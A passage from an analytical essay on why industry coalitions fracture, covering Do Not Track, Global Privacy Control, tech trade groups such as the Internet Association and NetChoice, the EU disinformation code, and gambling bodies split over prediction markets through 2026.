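The default also accounted for most of the signals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Tracking Do Not Track*, published before 2014, gives figures from Chitika, an advertising network that honoured the signal. About 8.4 per cent of its users sent it, far fewer than Zaneis reported. Internet Explorer 10 users made up 8 per cent of the sample, and 69 per cent of them sent the signal, so they were about two-thirds of all those who sent it. About 3 per cent of users of other browsers did so. Without Microsoft's default, the signal might have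 stayed rare enough for advertisers to honour it.

Privacy advocates could reply that a promise of this kind is worth little, because it costs a network more with every person who uses it. Mastria told the Senate about a study that associated European privacy rules with a 65 per cent fall in the effectiveness of advertising. On the pessimistic assumption that an advertisement shown to someone who opts out earns 65 per cent less, a network would lose about 2 per cent of its revenue if 3 per cent of people opted out, 16 per cent if a quarter did, and about a third if half did. The benefits of keeping the promise, mainly a better reputation and a smaller risk of legislation, do not grow nearly as fast. In the stay-or-leave condition, V therefore shrinks as more people opt out and eventually becomes negative.

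The record supports this second explanation more strongly, although Microsoft did break the alliance's terms. When Zaneis withdrew the offer, he dropped the objection to defaults and gave the number of signals as the reason. His remark is not conclusive, because the industry believed that defaults, antivirus programs and network equipment had inflated the number. But the advertisers also rejected signals that users had clearly chosen. Firefox sent the signal only if the user ticked a box, yet Mastria told the Senate that its maker, Mozilla, had also broken the agreement because the box did not explain that companies might still collect some data. Advertisers still did not honour the signal after Microsoft removed its default.

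Microsoft's decision to turn on Do Not Track by default hastened a conflict that would have happened anyway if enough people had turned it on themselves. Nobody can know whether enough would have. If few had, advertisers might have kept their promise to honor the signal, but only because it protected few people.

### Global Privacy Control

In October 2020 a group of privacy organisations, browser makers and publishers launched a successor, Global Privacy Control. It works almost the same way. The browser adds one line to each request to signal that the user does not want the site to sell or share their personal data.

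California's 2013 law on Do Not Track required websites only to disclose how they responded to the signal, so a site could comply by saying that it ignored the signal. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since January 2020, gave residents a right to stop companies selling their data, and the state's regulations let them use that right through a browser signal. In August 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the attorney general's charges, including that it had ignored one such signal, Global Privacy Control. In 2025 the state's privacy agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly for failing to honour these signals.

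By 2026 about a dozen states required companies to obey opt-out signals of this kind, including Delaware and Oregon, whose requirements took effect in January 2026. Another California law requires browser makers to offer the setting from 1 January 2027, which will probably lead more people to use it. Companies covered by these laws cannot withdraw if so many people opt out that complying becomes expensive.

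The states also had to decide whether to accept signals sent by default. Colorado rejects them from pre-installed browsers but accepts them from tools that people install because they are advertised as protecting privacy. Fielding and Singer had made nearly the same distinction for Do Not Track. An ordinary browser had to leave the signal off by default, but one with a name such as "UltraPrivacyFred" could turn it on. A Colorado regulator can enforce the distinction, whereas W3C had to rely on companies to accept it.

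No federal law requires companies to obey Global Privacy Control, the state laws that do require it exempt many small businesses, and a site that receives the signal can generally keep collecting data for its own use.

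## Social media: trade groups and codes that split for other reasons, 2021–2026

Many of the companies that fell out over Do Not Track also belonged to the same lobbying groups in Washington and signed the same European code of practice on disinformation. These coalitions split too, but new products were a smaller part of the reason. Companies also broke with their coalitions because they had a new owner, because politicians pressed them, or because a proposed law would have cost their rivals more than them.

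### The Internet Association and competition law

Google, Facebook, Amazon, eBay and ten other companies founded the Internet Association in September 2012. Protests had just stopped two anti-piracy bills that Hollywood wanted, and the internet companies decided they needed a lobby of their own. The association's chief executive, Michael Beckerman, called the members "fierce competitors" that still needed a "unified voice in Washington" (Mitchell, 2012, *New Internet lobbying group takes on Big Media*). Microsoft joined later.

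The members largely agreed on Section 230, the American law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post, but they never agreed on competition law. According to Politico's *CTRL-ALT-Delete* (2021), the association said at its founding that it would not lobby on competition law because it represented both large companies and their smaller rivals. Its members included Google and the review site Yelp, which had complained to regulators for years that Google favoured its own products in search results. Overly's *Internal divides cloud tech industry's antitrust defense* quotes a spokesman explaining in 2019 that the association worked by consensus and therefore "does not engage on competition policy".

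By taking no position on competition, the association could keep members on both sides of the issue. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which did take positions, told Overly that it had sometimes lost members over them. But silence became harder to justify as investigations of the largest companies multiplied. In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved six antitrust bills, and the association made no statement on any of them, although antitrust was the biggest political problem facing the largest members who paid for its lobbying.

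### How much Microsoft's move into other markets mattered

Microsoft's quarrels with the other large technology companies grew as it competed with them in more markets. In June 2020 its president, Brad Smith, urged antitrust regulators to examine app stores, some of which took 30 per cent of a developer's revenue. According to *Microsoft says antitrust regulators need to review app stores* (Bass and Gurman, 2020), Apple's rules had also stopped Microsoft from launching a cloud gaming service on the iPhone and iPad, in which games run in a data centre and the player's device only displays them.

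In early 2021 Microsoft backed an Australian law that would make Google and Facebook pay news publishers and might also help Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called this a chance to "combine good business with a good cause" in Axios' *Microsoft, Google at war over news* (2021). In March, in *Our ongoing commitment to supporting journalism*, Google accused Microsoft of "naked corporate opportunism", which it attributed to growing competition in cloud computing, search and other businesses. By July the two companies' 2016 agreement not to take their complaints to regulators had ended. Gershgorn (2021), in *Big Tech gears up for a regulatory mud fight*, reports that the dispute that ended it was over a Google tool for buying search advertisements, which Microsoft said did not support Bing's latest features.

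The association had ruled out a common position on competition law in 2012, so these moves cannot have prevented one. Most of the markets were also not new to Microsoft, which already had a search engine and an advertising network when the Do Not Track talks began. Cloud gaming was a new product category, but the company in Microsoft's way was Apple, which was not among the association's founders or the largest members that Politico named in 2021.

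The antitrust bills did more damage because they treated members unequally. According to Gershgorn, lawmakers had rewritten bills to exempt Windows and the Xbox games console, which earlier versions would have covered. Microsoft therefore had little need for a joint defence and stood to gain from laws that restrained its competitors. Its newer businesses contributed indirectly, by increasing that potential gain.

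Microsoft's later conduct supports this reading. In February 2022 it announced eleven principles for open app stores, while asking regulators to approve its purchase of the games publisher Activision Blizzard. It immediately applied only seven of them to its own Xbox console store. The other four would, among other things, have stopped it from requiring developers to use its payment system. Microsoft explained in *Adapting ahead of regulation* (2022) that it sells consoles at a loss and recovers the money through the store.

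### Why one departure closed the association

By 2021 the association was already weak. Facebook had backed changes to Section 230, and smaller members feared they could not afford the lawsuits that might follow. In 2020 Etsy, Snap and others formed a separate group, Internet Works, to defend the law. Many of the people who spoke to Politico also blamed a new chief executive, and a fifth of the 24 staff resigned in about six weeks.

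Microsoft and Uber left the Internet Association in November 2021. A Microsoft spokesperson told Axios, in *Scoop* (2021), that the company reviewed its memberships "as our business needs evolve", which could fit almost any motive. The association's board voted to dissolve it on 15 December. A source blamed the closure on Microsoft's departure and the group's paralysis over big policy questions, according to Axios' *Internet Association, once a top tech lobby, to fold* (2021).

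Microsoft paid the Internet Association between $800,000 and $1 million a year, and the association's revenue was about $10 million in 2019, so Microsoft's exit removed at most about a tenth of its income. NextEra had provided about 5 per cent of the income of the Nuclear Energy Institute, which survived losing it. The Internet Association closed because its other large members would not fill the gap. Emily Birnbaum, the Politico reporter who broke the story, said in Marketplace's *Is Big Tech too big to work together?* (2021) that they no longer found it valuable. They could also lobby on their own. Facebook spent $19.7 million on lobbying in 2020, about twice the association's income.

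Yelp's policy chief, Luther Lowe, said he had urged the association to expel its biggest members and that Yelp quit in 2019 when the leaders refused, according to a Financial Times report reproduced in Slashdot's *Big Tech Split Leads To Demise of Internet Association*. Without them, the smaller companies might have agreed on competition law, but Google, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft together paid roughly a third of the association's bills.

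### Snap and X support a bill their association is fighting

NetChoice, a right-leaning trade association that openly defended the large companies on antitrust, gained influence as the Internet Association declined. In January 2024 its members included Meta (formerly Facebook), TikTok, Snap and X (formerly Twitter). It was fighting the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in Congress that would require social media companies to let minors switch off addictive features and opt out of algorithmic recommendations. The companies would also have a duty to prevent and reduce harms to minors, such as those from posts promoting suicide or eating disorders, and would undergo an independent audit every year.

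Snap, the owner of Snapchat, endorsed the bill about a week before its chief executive was due to testify to a Senate committee. It was the first company to split publicly from NetChoice over the bill, according to Politico's *Snapchat breaks ranks to support kids safety bill*. X announced its support within days.

The bill would probably cost Meta and TikTok more than Snap. Instagram and TikTok fill a feed with posts that software selects, and the companies earn more when people keep scrolling. Opt-outs from recommendations and limits on features that prolong use would cut into that business directly. Snapchat also recommends videos, but people use it largely to message friends, so Snap would have less to change. According to The Hill's *Snap endorses Kids Online Safety Act ahead of tech CEO hearing*, Snap said that many of the provisions were "consistent with our existing safeguards", such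 as putting teenagers' accounts on the strictest privacy settings. If so, the law would make Snap's competitors pay for safeguards that Snap had already adopted.

This reasoning does not explain X, whose main product is a feed, and political pressure may be a better explanation. Issue One, a group that campaigned for the bill, said it was "no coincidence" that Snap backed it days before the hearing, and X's chief executive testified there too. But the heads of Meta, TikTok and Discord faced the same senators, and none of those companies had publicly backed the bill when Snap did. Meta instead proposed a law requiring app stores to obtain parents' consent before children download social media apps, which would shift the work to Apple and Google. Pressure made companies respond, and their business interests help explain the positions they took.

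Neither Snap nor X needed the bill to launch a new product. X's change of owner in 2022 may have made it more willing to break with its rivals, but that is speculation.

### Why they did not have to leave

A NetChoice spokesperson told Politico that the association does not necessarily represent the views of every member. Its general counsel, Carl Szabo, had made the same disclaimer in earlier Senate testimony about Google. NetChoice could therefore keep fighting the bill without punishing Snap or contradicting itself.

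Neither company is known to have resigned over the bill. Szabo (2024) still listed Snap as a member in a court declaration that July. The campaign group Accountable Tech (2024) had urged Snap to leave, pointing out that it paid dues to a body that had spent more than $1 million lobbying against this bill and other online safety measures. In February, Accountable Tech bought advertisements aimed at employees of both companies.

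The stay-or-leave condition can be extended to cover this kind of defection. Let p be the chance that a coalition expels a member that breaks with its position. A member that dissents and stays gains D and risks losing the future benefits of membership, so dissent pays if

D > p × δV/(1−δ).

In the earlier example those benefits were worth 18, so a gain of 10 did not make the member leave. But if a member that dissents has only a one in ten chance of being expelled, its expected loss is 1.8, so it will openly oppose the collective position while still paying its dues. When p is close to zero, as it seems to have been for Snap, almost any gain is enough to make a member dissent.

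This tolerance has advantages for a lobbying body. NetChoice kept Snap's money, and Snap kept a share in NetChoice's lawsuits against state internet laws. Courts have sometimes limited relief in such cases to the association's members, which gives companies a selective incentive to belong, of the kind Olson described. NetChoice has continued to sue, including a November 2026 case against New York over a law that would make websites display warning messages (Foster 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). The disadvantage is that lawmakers could cite Snap's support for the bill as evidence that the industry was divided. Senator Blackburn's office listed Snap, X and Microsoft among the bill's supporters in *What They Are Saying*.

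Pinterest has since done much the same. It endorsed the App Store Accountability Act, which would require app stores to verify users' ages, as Utah Policy's *Pinterest endorses Mike Lee's App Store Accountability Act* reports. NetChoice, which Szabo also listed Pinterest as a member of in 2024, campaigns against the act. Google, another NetChoice member, runs an app store, while Pinterest does not.

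The Kids Online Safety Act was still unsettled in the summer of 2026. Techdirt's *Protect the kids* describes a House package that included a revised version of the act. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that after the House passed a package of online safety bills, a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, and several senators called the House bills "toothless".

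### NetChoice removes TikTok, 2024

NetChoice expelled TikTok in May 2024, though not for dissent. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, was Chinese, and a new American law required TikTok to find another owner or face a ban. NetChoice had supported TikTok in several earlier court cases.

Two people told Politico that the office of Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, had pressed NetChoice to drop TikTok, according to Tubefilter's *Facing Congressional pressure, an influential advocacy group ends its relationship with TikTok* (2024). A third person, quoted in Muffett's *US Government forces NetChoice tech lobby group to eject TikTok*, said that nobody made a threat, but that NetChoice cut its ties after learning that the House committee on China would investigate groups associated with TikTok. TikTok accused Congress of "brazen efforts" to intimidate private organisations.

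All of these accounts rely on anonymous sources, but they agree that the pressure came from Congress. TikTok had broken no NetChoice rule and launched no product that the other members objected to. Its membership had become a problem for them because NetChoice depended on access to politicians, which an investigation could have threatened. TikTok had to leave even though it had not opposed NetChoice's position, while Snap remained a member after working against it. A coalition may thus lose a member because outsiders object to that member, and no rule about new products or disloyalty would prevent it.

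### Twitter leaves the European code, 2023

Online platforms, advertisers and others agreed on the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018 and strengthened it in 2022. Its signatories promised to report regularly on their work, including how much advertising revenue they had denied to people who spread disinformation (Cyprus Mail, *Twitter cannot hide from EU rules after exit from code*, 2023).

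Twitter joined the EU's disinformation code before Elon Musk bought the company in late 2022. Early in 2023 it was the only major platform that failed to submit a complete report. Its report was short of data and contained no commitment to support fact-checkers, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says* (2023). In late May Thierry Breton, the European commissioner for the internal market, warned Twitter that "you can run but you can't hide" when he announced that it had left the code.

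Twitter's change of owner is the best explanation. DW's *EU* (2023) notes that Musk had rolled back many of the company's moderation policies to try to make it profitable. The code committed the company to work he was cutting. The product was still largely the one Twitter had when it signed, and political pressure in Europe favoured staying. In the stay-or-leave condition, whoever controls the company estimates D and V, so a sale can change both estimates immediately while the business and the rule stay the same.

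The other large platforms did not follow Twitter in leaving the code. Věra Jourová, another commissioner, said that the code "remains strong", according to Euronews' *Bye bye birdie* (2023). Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were still signatories in 2025, but by then they had found a less conspicuous way than leaving to reduce their obligations.

### Platforms narrow their promises, 2025

In October 2024 the signatories asked the Commission and the EU's board of national regulators to recognise the code under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Companies could choose which of the code's commitments to accept. On 22 January 2025 the Commission published their new choices, and several major platforms had cut their commitments considerably, according to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice*. Democracy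 Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* calculated that platforms had dropped 31 per cent of their commitments, with major cuts in fact-checking, political advertising transparency and help for researchers.

News coverage that February described the same companies as strengthening their pledge. Digital Journal's *Facebook, TikTok harden EU commitment to tackle disinformation* counted 42 signatories and named X as the notable absentee. Because each member can accept less of the code, the number of signatories is a poor measure of it. In *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), the European Fact-Checking Standards Network complained that some platforms had ignored their commitments for years and were now formally abandoning them, while "still presenting themselves as active members". The network had its own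 interest in the commitments because it represents fact-checkers, whose work the platforms would have supported.

Two explanations fit the timing of the cuts. The approaching legal status made promises riskier to break, so companies had reason to withdraw those they were not keeping. Donald Trump had also returned to office on 20 January with allies who were hostile to European rules on online content. The new administration did not publicly criticize those rules until February, after the cuts, but the companies could have expected it to. Either explanation could account for the cuts without a new product, though the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

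### What the Digital Services Act compels

The act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, including harm to elections and public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. These duties applied to Twitter from August 2023 even though it had left the code, so Breton could say that "obligations remain".

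On 13 February 2025 the Commission and the board endorsed the code as a code of conduct under the act, with effect from 1 July. It became a benchmark for judging whether a large platform is reducing its risks well enough, according to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025). EUbusiness reports that regulators may accept full adherence as an appropriate way of reducing risk. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary, co-regulatory instrument, so Democracy Reporting International went too far in calling it "legally binding".

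Under the act, platforms can choose whether to sign the code and which commitments to accept, and they can withdraw from those commitments later. Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, which has to cover their commitments under such codes. Auditors can therefore report a broken commitment, but they no longer have one to check once the platform withdraws from it. The audit requirement makes commitments more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them.

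X still has to reduce the risks of disinformation, but it must show the Commission by other means that it is doing so. Under the act's preamble, regulators may also take into account a platform's unexplained refusal of the Commission's invitation to join a code. The platforms that stayed have kept reporting. In 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok published their first reports since the code gained its legal status, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation signatories publish their latest reports*.

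## Gambling: sportsbooks, casinos and prediction markets, 2025–2026

In November 2025, DraftKings and FanDuel, the two largest online betting companies in the United States, left the American Gaming Association (AGA), the trade body that represents casinos. Both named prediction markets as the reason. They had a new product at stake, unlike Snap and X, which broke with their trade association over a bill. Six months after DraftKings and FanDuel left, a charity that the same industry funds, unlike the AGA, admitted a prediction-market company, and other members left.

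### How a sports contract differs from a bet

A customer who backs a football team with a sportsbook is betting against the company. On an evenly matched game, the customer usually risks $110 to win $100, whichever team they pick. If two customers each bet $110 on opposite sides, the sportsbook collects $220, pays the winner $210 and keeps $10, or about 4.5 per cent.

On a prediction market, a customer can buy a contract that pays $1 if a team wins and nothing if it loses. If the contract costs 60 cents, someone else has paid 40 cents for the other side. The exchange earns money from fees, though Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, notes that Kalshi, the largest such exchange, sometimes takes part in the trades itself. The buyer still stands to lose 60 cents or gain 40 on the result of a game.

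In 2018 the Supreme Court let each state decide whether to allow sports betting. A sportsbook therefore needs a licence in every state where it operates, and must pay that state's gambling tax and follow its rules. Kalshi, by contrast, runs an exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees derivatives. These are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. Kalshi began offering sports contracts in January 2025, before that year's Super Bowl. It argues that they are "swaps", a kind of derivative that federal law places under the CFTC alone, and that state gambling laws therefore do not apply to them.

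| | Bet with a state-licensed sportsbook | Sports contract on a federal exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the other side | The sportsbook | Usually another trader |
| Regulator | The state's gambling commission | The CFTC |
| Where companies may offer it | States that have legalised it | Every state, according to the exchanges; many states disagree |
| State gambling tax | Yes | No |
| Minimum age | Usually 21 | 18 at Kalshi |
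| Tools to limit losses | State rules often require them | The customer decides whether to switch them on |

California and Texas, which together have about 70 million people, a fifth of the country, had not legalised sports betting by late 2025. DraftKings and FanDuel had helped to pay for a 2022 ballot measure to allow online betting in California, but voters rejected it by more than four to one. Federally regulated contracts offered a way into both states without a vote or a new state law.

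These two companies wanted new customers, not lower taxes. They said they would stay out of states where sports betting was already legal, and a state like Texas had no betting tax to avoid. Kalshi had the tax advantage, because it offered its contracts in states where licensed sportsbooks paid tax.

### The resignations of 17 November 2025

DraftKings and FanDuel took 71 per cent of sports betting revenue and 45 per cent of online casino revenue in the states that reported figures through September 2025, according to Legal Sports Report's *Predictions Ambitions Lead DraftKings, FanDuel Away From AGA*. In early November both companies announced plans to sell sports contracts. DraftKings had bought Railbird, a small exchange with CFTC approval, and FanDuel had partnered with CME, the Chicago futures exchange company.

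Nevada reacted first. On 12 November its Gaming Control Board announced that FanDuel's parent company, Flutter, had surrendered its licence and that DraftKings had withdrawn all its pending applications. Bloomberg Law's *FanDuel, DraftKings Leave Nevada Over Predictions Markets Bets* (2025) quotes the board's statement that the companies "intend to engage in unlawful activities". The companies lost little, since FanDuel ran a single sportsbook in Las Vegas and neither company had a licence for online betting in the state.

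The AGA's Public Policy Committee met in Washington the following Monday, 17 November, and discussed how prediction markets fitted into legal betting. Its executive committee met afterwards. The AGA opposed federal regulation of sports contracts. *DraftKings, FanDuel Resign From AGA* (Dorson, 2025) reports, citing sources, that the two companies resigned before the association could vote on their status. An AGA spokesperson said only that it had "accepted their request to relinquish their memberships". The Independent's *DraftKings and FanDuel resign from American Gaming Association over prediction markets* dates the announcements to 18 November, but both trade publications reported the resignations on the Monday.

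FanDuel said its direction was "not aligned with the American Gaming Association's current priorities". DraftKings said its plans "no longer fully align" with the association's. Neither company criticised the AGA, which replied that it expected to keep close ties with both.

Nobody has published the proposal that the AGA was ready to vote on. Its readiness to hold a vote at all distinguishes it from NetChoice, which let Snap support a bill that NetChoice was fighting. In the stay-or-leave condition, NetChoice kept p, the chance of expulsion, near zero. At the AGA, p had risen sharply by that evening, but V was small, so the threat of expulsion was weak.

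Membership in the American Gaming Association (AGA) was of little value to the two companies that resigned, because the Sports Betting Alliance handled most of the lobbying on sports betting and online casinos, the work that mattered most to them. The alliance's members were DraftKings, FanDuel, Fanatics, BetMGM and bet365. Legal Sports Report concluded that the resignations changed little beyond removing the two companies' logos from AGA events.

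DraftKings launched its prediction product on 19 December and FanDuel on 22 December. In late January 2026 FanDuel's parent was trading at $173.55, down from $223.97 on launch day, and DraftKings was at $30.58, below its high of $53.61 in the previous year. These prices are poor evidence of what the new business was worth, because casino shares had also fallen, for reasons that included fewer visitors to Las Vegas.

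### Buildings and licences against customer lists

Caesars, MGM and Penn, which own casinos, stayed in the AGA and out of prediction markets. Casino companies have mortgages, thousands of employees and hundreds of millions of dollars in property. They need customers to come to the building, where they also spend money on meals and shopping, and a contract traded remotely on a phone doesn't bring them there.

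A casino company also has far more to lose from a dispute with a state regulator. When Nevada objected, FanDuel gave up one sportsbook, whereas MGM would have been risking its hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. The same penalty therefore made leaving the coalition least costly for the companies with the most to gain.

Dorson (2026), in *AGA Evolution Continues As OpenBet, Sportradar Drop Memberships*, reports that DraftKings, Fanatics and FanDuel regard their customer databases as the key to an early lead in states that have not yet legalised betting. FanDuel began with daily fantasy sports, contests in which players pick imaginary teams, so it already had customers to sell to when states legalised betting after 2018. Similarly, if Texas legalises sports betting one day, a company that has sold contracts there for years will already have customers in the state. The gain from leaving therefore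 depended partly on future state laws.

The risk of losing state licences could still have deterred the online companies. InGame, a trade news site, reported that Ohio's regulator warned licensed operators in August 2025 that offering sports contracts in the state, directly or through a partner, could put their licences at risk. DraftKings and FanDuel heeded that warning by launching only in states without legal betting. Other regulators sent similar letters, but by late January 2026 none had taken enforcement action against a licence holder. If several large betting states had followed Nevada and treated a launch anywhere as grounds for losing a licence, the two companies would have been risking most of their existing revenue. The federal regulator had let Kalshi's sports contracts trade all year, which made leaving safer, much as the FTC's reversal in 1966 did for Lorillard.

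Whether a company owns casinos does not explain every case. Fanatics, which also has an online business and no casinos, launched a prediction product and left the AGA within weeks of DraftKings and FanDuel. But bet365, a British online bookmaker, stayed. When Dorson compared the AGA's membership lists in late January, after the annual renewal, DraftKings, FanDuel and Fanatics were the only operators missing. An online company could evidently decide that the new business was not worth the trouble, though bet365 has not publicly explained its reasons.

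Two suppliers were also missing. OpenBet provides risk management and location checks to companies including FanDuel and Fanatics, and Sportradar sells sports data to DraftKings and FanDuel. Sportradar said it had chosen not to renew "in the ordinary course of business", and OpenBet declined to comment. They may have followed their customers, but neither has said so, and suppliers also sell to companies that stayed.

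### The AGA after the split

Before November the AGA had members on both sides of the prediction market dispute, so it had to lobby carefully. One of Dorson's sources said the departures would allow it to be "completely full-throated". In December the AGA's president, Bill Miller, wrote to members that "sports event contracts are gambling, and gambling is regulated by states and tribes."

The mention of tribes reflected a new alliance between them and commercial casinos, which have often been on opposite sides. Tribal leaders called the partners "strange bedfellows". Native American tribes run casinos under federal law and agreements with their states, and an exchange that customers can reach from anywhere competes with them without any such agreement. On 12 January 2026 the AGA and the Indian Gaming Association wrote jointly to Congress against sports contracts, and in July both testified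 there against them.

The AGA could probably hold its position despite losing DraftKings and FanDuel because, by rough estimate, they earned a small share of the industry's revenue. *The AGA is calling an audible* (Adams, 2026) puts 2025 revenue at $17 billion for sports betting, $46 billion for tribal gaming and about $150 billion for the whole industry. If DraftKings and FanDuel had 71 per cent of sports betting nationwide, they earned about $12 billion from it, or 8 per cent of the industry total, excluding their online casinos. Tribal gaming, with which the AGA formed closer ties, earned nearly four times as much.

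The AGA also lost the members that knew most about online betting, and Kalshi was hiring from the same circle. Kalshi's head of corporate development, Sara Slane, had been a senior AGA executive and had helped to overturn the federal ban on sports betting, according to Front Office Sports' *Kalshi Gears Up for Legal Fight With States*. By September 2026 the AGA was united because the members who disagreed had left, and when it added a panel on prediction markets to its annual trade show that month, it promised to "showcase the strength of our unity".

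Both sides still wanted more states to legalise ordinary sports betting, and the Sports Betting Alliance kept working on that. BetMGM, which is half owned by MGM, belonged to it along with the companies that had just left the AGA. The alliance's narrow purpose helped, because members could pursue it without agreeing on what a sports contract is. The arrangement may weaken over time. A company that already sells contracts in Texas has less need of a Texas betting law, and legislators may wonder why they should license companies that started selling there without a licence.

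### Neutrality on online gambling, 2014

The AGA had handled a similar division differently a decade earlier. It had supported federal licensing of online poker, but its members disagreed bitterly about online gambling. Sheldon Adelson, who controlled the casino company Las Vegas Sands, wanted Congress to ban it, while Caesars and MGM wanted to offer it. In 2014 the AGA stopped taking a side.

By staying neutral, the AGA avoided choosing between its largest members, but it also stopped lobbying on what was then the industry's most important new product. Each camp financed its own campaign group, and members of Congress heard casino companies contradict one another with no association to speak for the majority. It is hard to say how much the AGA's neutrality changed. Congress did not pass the ban, and states legalised online casinos one at a time, which is roughly what might have happened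 if the AGA had kept lobbying.

Staying neutral on prediction markets in 2025 would have damaged the AGA more than staying neutral on online gambling had. States could license or refuse online gambling, so the AGA could take no position on it and still defend state licensing. Prediction markets bypass state licensing. Casinos depend on the states for permission to operate and for much of their protection from competitors, so an association that took no position on whether companies need a state's permission would have had little left to defend. An AGA spokesperson described its "core focus" as protecting state and tribal authority.

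The number of companies on each side also mattered. In 2014 the AGA's neutrality kept several of the biggest casino owners in the organisation. In 2025 only a few companies wanted the AGA to change its position, and most of them had another body to lobby for them.

### The problem gambling council takes Kalshi's money

The National Council on Problem Gambling (NCPG) is a non-profit that runs a national helpline and works to reduce gambling harm. Its members include state regulators and more than 30 state councils as well as companies, so it is not strictly an industry coalition, but gambling companies and sports leagues provide much of its money. When Kalshi joined, the NCPG's top "Platinum" level already included MGM Resorts, DraftKings, FanDuel and the National Football League, according to *MGM Resorts and BetMGM quit NCPG over Kalshi* (Thompson, 2026).

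On 18 May 2026 the NCPG announced that Kalshi would become a Platinum member and pay for a programme on "trader health and safety". Axios' *Kalshi joins National Council on Problem Gambling* (2026) noted that Kalshi still called what its customers do trading, not gambling. The NCPG accommodated this by creating a membership category for financial services and trading companies.

The sum was $2 million over two years, or $1 million a year. Some later reports call it a $2 million donation, which sounds like a single payment, but the NCPG's own announcement calls it a two-year investment. NCPG's *Introducing the Financial Trader Health and Safety Initiative* lists the uses as national infrastructure, public awareness and support, and research and education.

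The NCPG says it takes no position on whether any gambling product should be legal. For years it relied on that neutrality to keep casinos, regulators and treatment providers in one organisation, but neutrality did not prevent the departures in the table. They are listed in the order they took effect, which differs from the order in which they became public.

| Date in 2026 | Who left | When it became public |
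|---|---|---|
| 31 May | Nevada Council on Problem Gambling, a state affiliate | 11 August |
| June | Ohio Casino Control Commission, a regulator | September |
| 1 July | Michigan Gaming Control Board, a regulator | Early July |
| 18 November | MGM Resorts and BetMGM | Days later |

Ohio's regulator was the first to leave the NCPG, although Michigan's received the attention. Ohio had fined Kalshi $5 million for illegal gambling about a month before the council took Kalshi's money. In a letter quoted in Johnson (2026), *NCPG Needs to Reassess Its Industry Funding Model After Ohio's Exit*, the Ohio commission said it could not associate with organisations affiliated with companies engaged in illegal gambling. Michigan's letter ended with almost the same sentence, so the two regulators had probably consulted each other.

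Johnson and others count Nevada as a third regulator, but the Nevada Council is a non-profit, and its exit is the only one whose cause is disputed. Its director, Trey Delap, told Gentry (2026), in *Nevada problem gambling group cuts ties with national organization over Kalshi deal*, that months of discussion had revealed a "fundamental difference" over new gambling risks. The NCPG's board president replied in an internal email that the Nevada Council had missed the 30 April renewal deadline, when the Kalshi deal was still confidential. Both accounts can be partly right, given the dates in *NCPG Accuses NV Council Of Misrepresenting Kalshi-Related Exit*. The Nevada Council cannot have missed the deadline in protest against a deal it did not know about. But Delap wrote on 1 June, two weeks after the deal was announced, that his council was "pausing" its renewal, and the NCPG answered that no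 such option existed and that the membership had ended the day before.

In late June the NCPG said in a statement headed "Membership and Donations Do Not Equal Endorsement" that donors have no authority over its governance, policies or research, according to Legal Sports Report's *Michigan Gaming Control Board Leaves NCPG Over Kalshi's Membership*. Critics doubted this because BetMGM's director of responsible gambling, Rich Taylor, was then on the board. Louis Ruggiero, a recovering gambling addict who hosts a podcast, told Johnson that Kalshi had "bought a seat at the table". The NCPG defends taking industry money on the grounds that the federal government provides no dedicated funds for treating or preventing problem gambling.

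The council's executive director, Heather Maurer, resigned in September after nine months in the job. The council gave no reason, Tupikova reported in *NCPG Executive Director Heather Maurer Resigns After Nine Months* (2026). By then, Massachusetts regulators were considering whether to leave.

On 18 November the compliance chiefs of MGM Resorts and BetMGM wrote to the NCPG to end both companies' memberships immediately, citing its acceptance of Kalshi, and Taylor gave up the board seat. Rybaltowski (2026), in *MGM Resorts latest to leave NCPG over prediction market stance*, points out that the minimum age is 18 at Kalshi and 21 at most licensed sportsbooks. The NCPG supports a minimum gambling age of 21. MGM also had a commercial reason to object, because Kalshi competes with BetMGM without paying state taxes. Neither the age limit nor the competition explains why MGM waited six months to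 leave.

The companies that left the AGA to sell sports contracts had no such quarrel with the NCPG, and DraftKings and FanDuel sponsored its conference that summer. Within one year, the online companies left the AGA because it opposed the contracts, and a casino company left the NCPG because it tolerated them.

Neutrality worked for the AGA in 2014 because it only had to stop speaking on the issue, and members could carry on as they liked. The Internet Association's silence on competition law lasted nine years for the same reason. The NCPG, however, had to either accept or refuse Kalshi's application and money. Regulators that were suing Kalshi saw acceptance as taking its side, and Michigan's director wrote that it "directly undermines state enforcement actions". Kalshi would presumably have seen a refusal as taking the states' side. An organisation can stay neutral in a dispute among its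 members more easily than on whether an applicant is breaking the law.

### Courts, Congress and the CFTC in December 2026

The legal question was still open a year after the AGA split. In April 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, sided with Kalshi, according to Grigera Naón's *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June* (2026). In August the Ninth Circuit, in the West, sided with Nevada and held that trading Kalshi's sports contracts is gambling, according to CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win in fight over who regulates*. By 9 November three appeals courts had ruled, splitting two to one, and three petitions were pending at the Supreme Court.

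New Jersey had filed one of them in September. Ohio and 38 other states supported it, as did the National Football League and the Cabazon Band, the California tribe whose 1987 Supreme Court victory led to modern tribal casinos (Tupikova, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, 2026). New York was suing Kalshi for $36 billion.

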